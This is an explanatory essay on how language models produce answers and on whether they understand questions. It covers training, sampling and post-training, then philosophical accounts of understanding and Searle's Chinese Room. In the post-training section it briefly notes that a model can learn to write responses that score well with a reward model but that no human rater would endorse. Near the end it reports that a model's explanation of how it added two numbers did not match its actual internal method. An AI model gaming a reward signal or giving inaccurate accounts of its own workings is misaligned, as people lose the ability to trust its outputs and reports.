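# Do language models understand the questions they answer? Next-token prediction, emergence and complexity from simple processes

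## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Its core is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers run the network over a vast body of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, at each point. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was the first such model to become widely known. By 2025 language models had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, as Keller and Eisenmann recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), and later models have gone further.

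Some researchers think language models have something like human linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this dispute to much older ones about language and mind. They point out that Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to answer meaningfully whatever anyone said to it. Machines now do something that at least looks like this, and the dispute is now about whether a system that produces answers by predicting text understands the questions.

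The companies with the strongest models publish few details of how they build them. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the methods as undisclosed for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Open models provide much of the missing information. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six models with their data, training logs and code. Most of the exact figures below come from the largest of these models.

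### Tokens and probabilities

A network calculates with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. This split doesn't follow the word's grammatical parts, but the network can work with any pieces as long as the cuts are consistent. The vocabulary of the largest K2-Horizon model holds 250,624 tokens.

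Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token on that list as the one that comes next, given all the tokens so far. This sounds like a narrow task. But the probability of any text, however long, breaks up exactly into steps of this kind:

P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which is exact and requires no assumptions about language. So a system that assigns probabilities to the next token at every point also determines a probability for every possible text, including every possible answer to a question. For example, the correct answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" is "No", since 91 is 7 × 13. If the network gives "No" a probability of 0.62 after this question, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the two-token answer "No." has a probability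 of 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31.

### The loss and gradient descent

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the network predicts. At each position in a training text, the network has given some probability p to the token that actually came next, and the penalty at that position is −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. The loss is the average penalty. For these three tokens it is 1.80, the same as if the network had given each of them a probability of about one in six.

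Because logarithms turn products into sums, lowering the average loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. Logarithms also make the loss large when a network is confident and wrong. Suppose that writers follow a certain phrase with "yes" seven times in ten and with "no" three times in ten. A network that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. One that assigns 0.99 to "yes" has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is so large when "no" appears. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

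Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers could nearly always have gone on in some other way. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which founded information theory, defined the entropy of a source of text, which is roughly the average loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. Shannon estimated that the structure of English, over stretches of up to about eight letters, determines half of what people write, and that they choose the other half freely.

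The weights start out random, and the loss starts near 12.4 per token, the value for a network that spreads its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each batch of text, it uses calculus to compute how fast and in which direction the loss would change if any given weight moved slightly, and it does this for all the weights at once. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch. Each token is the correct answer to a prediction from the tokens before it, so the text needs no separate labels, and no one enters rules of grammar or facts about prime numbers at any stage.

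The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 379 billion weights, and its makers trained it at this stage on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Their pre-training data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists data generated by other models, alongside public web text and private datasets. So it is no longer quite right to say that language models are trained on what humans have written.

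### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token in the input, a transformer keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates as the calculation proceeds. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the list has 6,144 entries. At first, the state depends only on the token itself. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the initial state for "bat" may include features related to both animals and sport.

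The states then pass through a stack of layers, 61 in this model. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, every position receives a weighted mixture of information from itself and the positions before it, and the weights depend on the states at those positions. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the state for "bat" can lose its animal features. In a sentence from Millière and Buckner, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the state at "it" can take up information from "class". The feed-forward step then transforms each state separately. Each step adds its result to the existing state, so a state that at first represented a single token gradually comes to carry information about its context.

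After the last layer, the network uses the state at the final position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the question about 91, the probability of "No" depends only on that final state, so any information the network has computed about 91 and about primes has to reach that state to affect the answer.

### Where chance enters

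Given the same weights and the same text, the network computes the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Chance comes in afterwards, when a program uses those probabilities to pick one token. The distinction between a model's distribution and a particular sample from it is central to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026).

Suppose a user puts the question about 91 to an assistant that answers immediately. The probabilities here are illustrative. The tokenizer splits the question into tokens, and the program adds a few special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The network runs through all its layers and assigns a probability of 0.62 to "No", 0.35 to "Yes", and 0.03 to the other quarter of a million tokens combined. The program draws a random number, which selects "No". It appends "No" to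 the text and runs the network on the longer text, where a comma now has the highest probability. The program keeps drawing and appending tokens, producing "No, 91 is 7 × 13", until it draws a special token that marks the end.

On another run with the same weights and the same question, the model may draw "Yes" first. Every later probability then depends on a text that already contains "Yes", and the most likely continuation is a fluent sentence saying that 91 is prime. A model that favours the right answer can therefore still give a wrong one, and a single right answer may be luck. Finding out what a model can do requires asking it more than once or reading the probabilities directly.

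The next token can be drawn in different ways. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, which removes chance. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of one half, the odds of "No" against "Yes" in the example rise from 62:35 to about 76:24. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. At a total of 0.95, only "No" and "Yes" would remain. None of these settings changes the weights, which, as Lin notes, stay fixed after training. A model in use does not learn from its conversations, though the product around it may store notes and feed them back in as text.

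### Why a table of frequencies is not enough

Shannon used frequency tables to predict the next symbol in 1948, long before neural networks were used for it. He drew symbols at random from the 26 letters and the space, first with equal probabilities, then with their frequencies in English, where E has a probability of about 0.12 and W about 0.02. Next he made each letter depend on the one before, and then on the two before. The output became more like English. When each letter depended only on the one before, the output included "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE". When he switched to whole words, each depending on the word before, it included "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

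For the samples with context, Shannon used a book instead of frequency tables. He opened it at random and wrote down a letter, then opened it at another page, read until he met that letter, and wrote down the one after it. Repeating this gives the same kind of sample as a table of letter-pair frequencies, without the work of compiling one. The samples had reasonably good structure over about twice the range that the method took into account. He stopped there because "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

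Even a computer could not store a table with a row for every context that might turn up. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, there are about 4 × 10²¹ possible contexts of four tokens and about 10⁵⁴ of ten, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Training data could not fill the table either. The largest training runs in *K2-Horizon* used 22 trillion tokens, which could put an entry in fewer than one in a hundred million of the four-token rows.

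Most of those rows are gibberish, but even a table of only the sequences that occur in real text would be very large. According to Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, a table of all five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with the length of the sequences. Instead of building a table, they used a version of Shannon's book method, with a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens as the book. They indexed the corpus so that a computer could take any passage, find the longest stretch of its ending that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and count what came next there.

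They tested the method on human-written text kept out of the corpus. It predicted 29% of tokens correctly using five-token sequences and 47% using matches of unlimited length. Accuracy rose above 75% when the matching sequence had sixteen tokens or more, but most were shorter. The median usable sequence was seven tokens long, including the predicted one, so the method typically had six tokens to go on and ignored everything earlier in the document. That is a serious loss when the subject was established pages earlier. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had already allowed for structure that extends over paragraphs and chapters, and had warned that the statistics of such structure become erratic and depend heavily on the kind of text.

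A neural network uses the same weights to calculate probabilities for every context, rather than looking them up in a table, so it can produce a full set of probabilities even for a passage nobody has written before. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, less than a thirtieth of the size of the five-token table, although the model trained on about ten times as much text and can take in contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Lin's words, the result of training is "not a table of canned completions". Networks do memorise some passages word for word, and philosophers still find uses for an imaginary table with every row filled in, but no real system answers questions with one.

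### From base model to assistant

Training on next-token prediction alone yields a base model, which treats a question as text to continue. After "Is 91 a prime number?" it might well produce "Is 97 a prime number?", since the first question could come from a worksheet. Millière and Buckner describe base models as engines of plausible completion that cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training by how answers are judged: against example answers, by a learned model of people's preferences, or by a computer program.

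To train the model on example answers, engineers collect questions with good answers and use the same method as before, lowering the same loss. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for reading documents, defines this loss in a typical way, as minus the logarithm of the probability of each token of the target answer, given the input and the answer's earlier tokens. After enough examples, an answer becomes the most likely text to follow a question.

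Many requests have no single right answer for the model to copy. For these, developers have people compare pairs of responses, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Anthropic pays crowd workers for this kind of comparison. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, keeps this method for open-ended quality, which has no automatic check. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, the language model can learn to write responses that score well but that no human rater would endorse.

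Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the result. Mellum 2's developers used programmatic checks because every problem in their training set had a clear test and because, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, a reward model's errors could swamp the training signal. In the method they adapted, the model attempts the same problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Random sampling is useful here because identical attempts would get the same score, leaving nothing to compare. The same problem arises if every attempt fails, which is one reason developers usually begin with example answers. The K2 Team used this kind of training on separate copies of its largest model for web search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following,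 then merged their weights into one model.

Post-training changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, 0.62 for "No" estimates how likely text like the training text is to continue with that word. In an assistant, it is the model's tendency to say "No" after training has favoured answers that people preferred or programs accepted. The assistant still outputs a distribution over next tokens, but that doesn't settle whether it is "just" a next-token predictor. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of them. The boundary between the training stages has also blurred. The K2 Team put worked reasoning and examples of instruction-following into its data well before post-training began, so a base model of 2026 may already have been trained on many questions with answers.

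### Reasoning in writing

Most leading models no longer answer immediately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Reinforcement learning is the general term for training a model by scoring its attempts, as the checking programs above do. The model produces its chain of thought token by token, like any other text, and users often can't read all of it.

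Writing out intermediate steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and so can do only a fixed amount of calculation before it produces each token. If a model asked whether 91 is prime must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", it has a single pass through the layers in which to factorise 91. If it first writes that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and then that 7 × 13 = 91, each of those tokens adds another pass and becomes part of the text used to predict later tokens. The factorisation is then in the text before the model answers, and the probability of "No" may have risen from 0.62 to nearly 1. In training with checkable rewards, a program scores only the final answer, and training makes the whole chain of tokens that led to a correct answer more probable, so developers don't have to supply the intermediate steps. Keller and Eisenmann cite improvements from such written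 steps on logic and relational reasoning tasks.

Some models do part of this extra work without writing anything down. A looped transformer passes its internal states through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, relayed a report that GPT-6 Astra also loops, along with OpenAI researchers' reply that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thought the report very likely true but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Astra still writes out a chain of thought. Looping lengthens the calculation between one written token and the next, which in every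 transformer consists of operations on lists of numbers and leaves no written record.

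## What it would mean to understand a question

A woman who is thirty weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and a blood pressure of 162 over 98. If her doctor could ask about only one other symptom, which should it be? Disturbed vision is a good answer, because her signs suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that can also affect sight. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, take this case from an experiment on one of Anthropic's models. Before turning to the model, it is useful to imagine some people answering the question.

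"Understands the question" can mean grasping what the words say, grasping the subject well enough to answer for the right reasons, or having the conscious experience of understanding. A person can have some of these without the others. A receptionist may follow every word of the question and read the right answer off a card without knowing why it is right. An obstetrician who reads no English may know the disease thoroughly but be unable to make out the question until someone translates it. Another obstetrician, at the end of a long shift, may answer correctly for the right reasons and feel nothing in particular. A student may mistake the case for gallbladder trouble and still feel that everything fits. In people the three mostly go together, so we usually use one word for all of them, but they may not go together in a machine.

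Philosophers have written most about understanding a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) focuses on understanding the natural world and other people, and only occasionally discusses languages and concepts. The experience of understanding is the hardest of the three to investigate in a machine. Asking a model about it doesn't help much, since the training text is full of descriptions of what understanding feels like, and a model could produce similar ones whether or not it had the experience. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats models' self-reports as weak evidence.

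### The main accounts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define "think" because a definition based on common usage would settle the question by opinion poll. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Applied to understanding, the test is whether a system's answers fit the questions as well as those of a person who understands. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of it. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further than Turing, claiming that an input-output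 architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever the internal structure behind it.

The receptionist with the card would pass a test of one question, so the obvious remedy is to ask more questions and vary them. This is close to the view of Alison Hills and Henk de Regt that understanding is a cluster of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so grasps how the fact relates to the reasons for it, and can therefore explain it and deal with new cases. The test is whether the answers stay correct when the details change but the structure of the problem doesn't, and whether they change when the structure does. For example, an obstetrician would give the same answer if the patient had a different name and age, but not if the patient were a man with the same pain.

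According to Jonathan Kvanvig, such abilities rest on a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, connects this idea with what the Greeks called *episteme*, the good of seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related. This suggests checking whether a person's answers to related questions fit together, for example whether their diagnosis agrees with what they say about the disease's course, complications and treatment.

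For James Woodward and Michael Strevens, understanding an outcome means knowing which factors it causally depends on and what would happen if they were different. A student who has memorised a textbook chapter may give coherent answers and still fail this test, with no idea what would change if a drug lowered the patient's blood pressure without curing the disease. The test suits medicine better than mathematics. Nothing causes 91 to be composite, and no one can make it prime to see what would happen, yet some people understand why it isn't prime and others only know that it isn't.

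Having the right explanation is also not enough. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that one must grasp it, and that a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't say how wiring could do that. The child knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Wei writes t : φ for "t explains φ" and K for "the person knows that", which gives, schematically:

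Knowing why φ: there is a t such that K(t : φ)

Understanding why φ: there are t₁ and t₂ such that K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

Here t₁ is the faulty wiring, and t₂ is whatever explains how faulty wiring starts fires. The child knows only t₁. Explanations can go deeper, so Wei's logic has levels of understanding, and anyone who reaches a higher level also meets the lower ones. A schoolchild, a physics student and an astrophysicist can all understand why the Earth orbits the Sun, but at different levels. Whether a model understands something may likewise have no yes-or-no answer until someone says which level is required.

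Finally, Philip Kitcher and Daniel Wilkenfeld connect understanding with unification or compression, which means having a compact rule from which many facts follow. A pupil could memorise all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but one who learns the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. On this view, we can test understanding by seeing how far correct answers extend beyond the cases already seen.

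On one influential view, understanding a question, as opposed to its subject, means recovering what the person who asked it intended to communicate. "Can you think of anything else to ask her?" is literally a yes-or-no question, but a doctor who answered only "yes" would have missed the point. The test is whether an answer fits what the asker wanted to know when the words alone don't settle it. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering model has no understanding of what its users want to know. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that prediction itself can push a model towards this understanding. What people write depends on what they believe and want, and models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of those beliefs and wants while predicting the next word.

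The experiments that Keller and Eisenmann review, on models now several generations old, had mixed results. GPT-4 beat people on tests of irony and other non-literal language, but those tests may have been in its training data. When other researchers wrote new tests of reasoning about people's mental states, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. GPT-3.5 could work out that someone who finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, but it often gave the same kind of answer when the bag was transparent. In later work, many such errors disappeared once the text said that people can see through a transparent bag. This suggests that the models lacked knowledge about bags rather than about beliefs, and it illustrates that working out what people mean takes some knowledge of the world they are talking about.

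### Two sides and three tiers

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a field evenly divided over whether models understand language. Those who think they do point to their performance. Opponents reply that models have learned the form of language without experience or mental models of what it describes, so a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Because the survey asked about any possible model, better models would not necessarily have narrowed the disagreement. The survey also didn't define "non-trivial sense", so some respondents may have disagreed only about what counts as understanding.

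Mitchell and Krakauer break the dispute into separate questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in a system that only relates tokens to one another? If not, do models form anything like the concepts that people understand with? And if they don't, could enormous systems of correlations serve the same function, perhaps as a new, nonhuman form of understanding? By concepts they mean mental models of things, situations and oneself that include causal knowledge. In their account, human understanding involves both compression and causal explanation. For example, Kepler's ellipses replaced Ptolemy's clumsy system of circles upon circles, and Newton's gravity then explained the ellipses.

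They judged that the models of 2022 showed only limited signs of such understanding, and warned against inferring it from test scores. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answers. When they removed those clues, BERT did no better than random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that any test for a very large model might contain clues too subtle for people to notice. This is a fair warning about any particular test, but it goes too far as a general argument. If every success may rest on an unnoticed clue, no behaviour could ever count as evidence of understanding, and the only option left is to examine how the model gets its answers.

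Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take that route. They start from the idea that understanding is a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the many ways in which one thing can turn up. The model has a feature, a direction in its internal activity, that responds to preeclampsia whether the text names the disease or describes it, and in whatever language.
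- State-of-the-world understanding connects features with one another as the facts connect them, for example preeclampsia with disturbed vision, and keeps track as the facts change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Instead of recalling sums one by one, the model has a circuit, a set of components that work together, which computes them.

The tiers replace a general question about language models with one about a particular model and task. The same model might compute sums by a rule, recall facts about diseases and rely on word frequencies for other tasks. But the framework will persuade only those who accept its starting point. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, holds that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. No arrangement of features and circuits would meet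 her objection, which concerns the model's relation to things outside it.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They think it is a mistake to start from a theory of understanding or from the model's internals. They then argue that whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and that whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it and therefore believes them. Answering is also a speech act, and so an action, and they hold that actions come with intentions and intentions come with goals. They add that anything that chooses actions to reach goals and chooses answers to fit questions can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive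 agent, but they set aside whether it is conscious.

They offer these links as good evidence, not as definitions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to suspect Jones, even though an innocent person could be standing there. Similarly, they say, the mere possibility of a system that answers well but understands nothing, as in John Searle's Chinese Room, doesn't cancel the evidence that a real system understands. They also criticize anyone who accepts that a model answers questions but denies that it knows anything. Teachers judge what students know by what they can answer, and refusing to do the same for a model without a relevant difference is special pleading.

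Much therefore depends on the opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by pointing out how good people are at telling things with minds from things without. They would put the success rate well above 99%, and they note that people soon saw through ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. But people built this record when nothing without a mind could keep up a conversation. How strongly an observation supports a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that something that understands gives sensible answers 90% of the time, and something that doesn't gives them 0.1% of the time. Sensible answers then favour understanding by 900 to 1. If training on human writing lets a system without understanding give sensible answers half the time, the ratio falls to 1.8 to 1. Sensible answers would still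 be evidence of understanding, but much weaker, and we can't tell from the old success rate which ratio applies to a language model.

The popular claim that a model is "just autocomplete" is no better supported. Cappelen and Dever compare it to arguing that because Michael Jordan is a basketball player, he is just a basketball player. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the closely related mistake of treating a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

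A subtler reply accepts talk of what models know and think as a convenient fiction. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows" she is a computer scientist but "thinks" she wrote a paper that the speaker has never heard of. This is easier than describing how the model's weights make it likely to produce certain strings, and it helps make sense of the conversation. The idea owes something to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Another version, which Cappelen and Dever attribute to Mallory, compares users to children at a pretend tea party. The model's text is a prop, like a leaf that stands for a teacup, and users pretend that someone is speaking.

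Cappelen and Dever answer that people don't treat such talk as a fiction. Someone who says the fridge is angry will take it back when challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT told them the way to central London will insist that it did. People also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered a question, using "answered" once for both. And pretending takes effort, so people eventually stop, whereas no one seems to tire of treating ChatGPT's output as answers. These are good reasons to think that users mean what they say. They don't show that what users say is true, since a way of talking can be sincere and useful but false. Shanahan's version also doesn't depend on anyone pretending.

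The fiction reply also has a weakness. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models* that we attribute understanding to other people, too, because it lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their minds work. If attributing understanding is only a useful way to predict behavior, it is no more a fiction about models than about people. Anyone who thinks it is more than that has to say what people have that models lack. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests checking whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals. A model that argued for whatever the last message suggested would fail that test, even if it answered questions about Paris well.

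### Whether the question matters

Many people who work with these systems see no need to settle any of this. The Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos, who expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases, told the Harvard Gazette that what the systems do is certainly useful, whether or not it counts as understanding. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) carried a complaint about philosophers who ask whether anyone would care how researchers found a cure for cancer if it worked.

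A cure is a favourable example, because a trial can show that it works regardless of how anyone found it. A proof that a computer can check is another. The doctor with the pregnant patient, however, has to decide whether to rely on an answer before she can find out whether it is right. Queloz and Beckmann base what they call the reintroduction argument on cases like hers. They also direct it at people who think we should describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms.

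Suppose the doctor avoids all talk of understanding. Describing the model as a series of matrix multiplications doesn't help her, because the description is equally true when the model is right and when it is wrong. Its overall test score could hide the failures that matter to her. On a diagnostic test of 1,000 cases, the model would score 95% if it got 940 of the 960 ordinary cases right and only 10 of the 40 unusual ones. Its success rate would then be 25% on the sort of case for which a doctor wants a second opinion. She could ask for its record on cases like this one, but which cases are relevantly similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, which is what she is trying to find out.

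She therefore needs to know something about how the model reaches its answers that will carry over to a new case. The accounts of understanding imply four tests: whether the answer depends on what makes a difference to the disease (the causal account), whether it would stay the same if the question were reworded (ability), whether it fits the model's other answers (connection), and whether the model has found a rule behind its cases (compression). Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who separates trustworthy from untrustworthy answers in this way has brought back the concept of understanding without using the name.

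The argument shows that the question sometimes matters, but its conclusion about the concept of understanding is less secure. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers know that its circuit adds correctly, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands addition. If a reliable process of the right kind is enough for understanding, then the calculator understands addition. If it isn't enough, the doctor can ask for such a process without asking for understanding. The argument also applies only to understanding a subject. Someone can accept that a model has everything the doctor needs and still deny that it grasps what words mean or experiences anything.

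Queloz and Beckmann do accept that the everyday concept of understanding needs changing before it fits models, partly because they see a model as many mechanisms working in parallel. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that mirrors the parts of the subject relevant to the task, activates correctly in that case, and controls what the model says. A calculator seems to meet this definition for addition, so the definition is far from ordinary usage.

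A doctor at the bedside can test a model by changing the details of the case and seeing whether the answer changes as it should, or by asking about treatment and complications. She can't check whether its circuitry is sound, because that requires examining the model's internals. The model's explanation of its own reasoning is less informative than a colleague's would be. When researchers asked one of Anthropic's models how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school, but they found by analyzing its internal activity that it had reached 95 by another method.

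## The Chinese Room and the giant lookup table

The philosophers John Searle, in 1980, and Ned Block, in 1981, each argued that a system's answers can't prove it understands, no matter how long it is tested. Each imagined a system that gives all the right answers and understands nothing. Searle thought his system lacked understanding because all it does is run a program, while Block's lacks it because it only looks up replies that other people wrote. A trained network also runs a program, so Searle's reason would apply to it, but Block's would not, because the network can't be looking up all its replies.

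### Searle's room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story of the kind it handled, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

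Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and he works out which characters to pass back by following the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, he is receiving stories and questions and returning answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does without understanding a word of the stories, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand them either.

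He later set out the argument as numbered premises, for example in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, a 1990 article that MIT excerpts for its philosophy students. In plainer words, they are:

1. Programs are formal. A program specifies operations on symbols by their shapes, without reference to what they mean.
2. Minds have meanings. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.

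It follows that running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

This conclusion is narrower than people often assume. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he left open whether other materials could do what brains do. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that understanding consists only of having the right program. Someone could accept all three premises and still believe that a particular computer understands, as long as they attribute its understanding to something besides its program.

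### The replies

Searle uses the story of the room to support premise 3, and the systems reply challenges that support. The man is only one part of the system that produces the answers, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. If so, manipulating symbols can be enough for meaning, and Searle was wrong to look for understanding only in the man.

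Searle answered by having the man memorise the rule book and do all the calculations in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. The whole system is then inside him, but he still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Some defenders reply that a subsystem of the man understands Chinese. Searle objected that by this standard a stomach might understand things too, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

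The memorising step is less conclusive than it looks, because it assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Jack Copeland's counterexample that parts of our brains solve tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls, though few of us could solve one on paper. David Cole made a related point. If someone outside the room asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If there is a mind behind those answers, it isn't Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence against it, though this doesn't prove that such a mind exists.

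Other critics make the robot reply. They agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. They don't challenge premise 3, but they dispute whether premise 1 describes the whole machine, since a symbol that the camera produces whenever a hamburger is in view has a connection with hamburgers as well as a shape. Searle pointed out that they had given up the claim that the program is sufficient. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to shuffle. This answer has the same weakness as the memorising step. The connections with hamburgers exist whether or not he knows about them, so his ignorance doesn't show that they make no difference.

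The brain-simulator reply is an objection to premise 3 based on a program that reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. If she understands the story, the argument goes, it is hard to see how a program with the same structure could fail to. Searle responded by imagining the simulation built from water pipes instead of electronics. The man opens and closes valves according to the rule book, each connection stands for a synapse, and the answers come out of the pipes. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the power of real neurons to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

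But some activities do seem to remain the same activity when carried out in another medium. In 1948 Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions for a person who need not know the game or even that the symbols are chess moves. An opponent outside the room could still lose to it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether understanding is more like rain or more like chess. The water-pipe example doesn't settle that, but only makes the comparison to rain feel natural. Cole turned the same kind of intuition around by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they understood English.

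In the 1990 article, Searle relied less on what the man in the room notices. He called premise 3 a logical truth and defended it by imagining that the man gets bored and reads the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the shapes makes one reading correct. This is a better argument than the original story, because it would hold even if the systems reply were right about the man. It shows that shape alone doesn't determine meaning, but leaves open whether something else about a physical system that manipulates symbols could.

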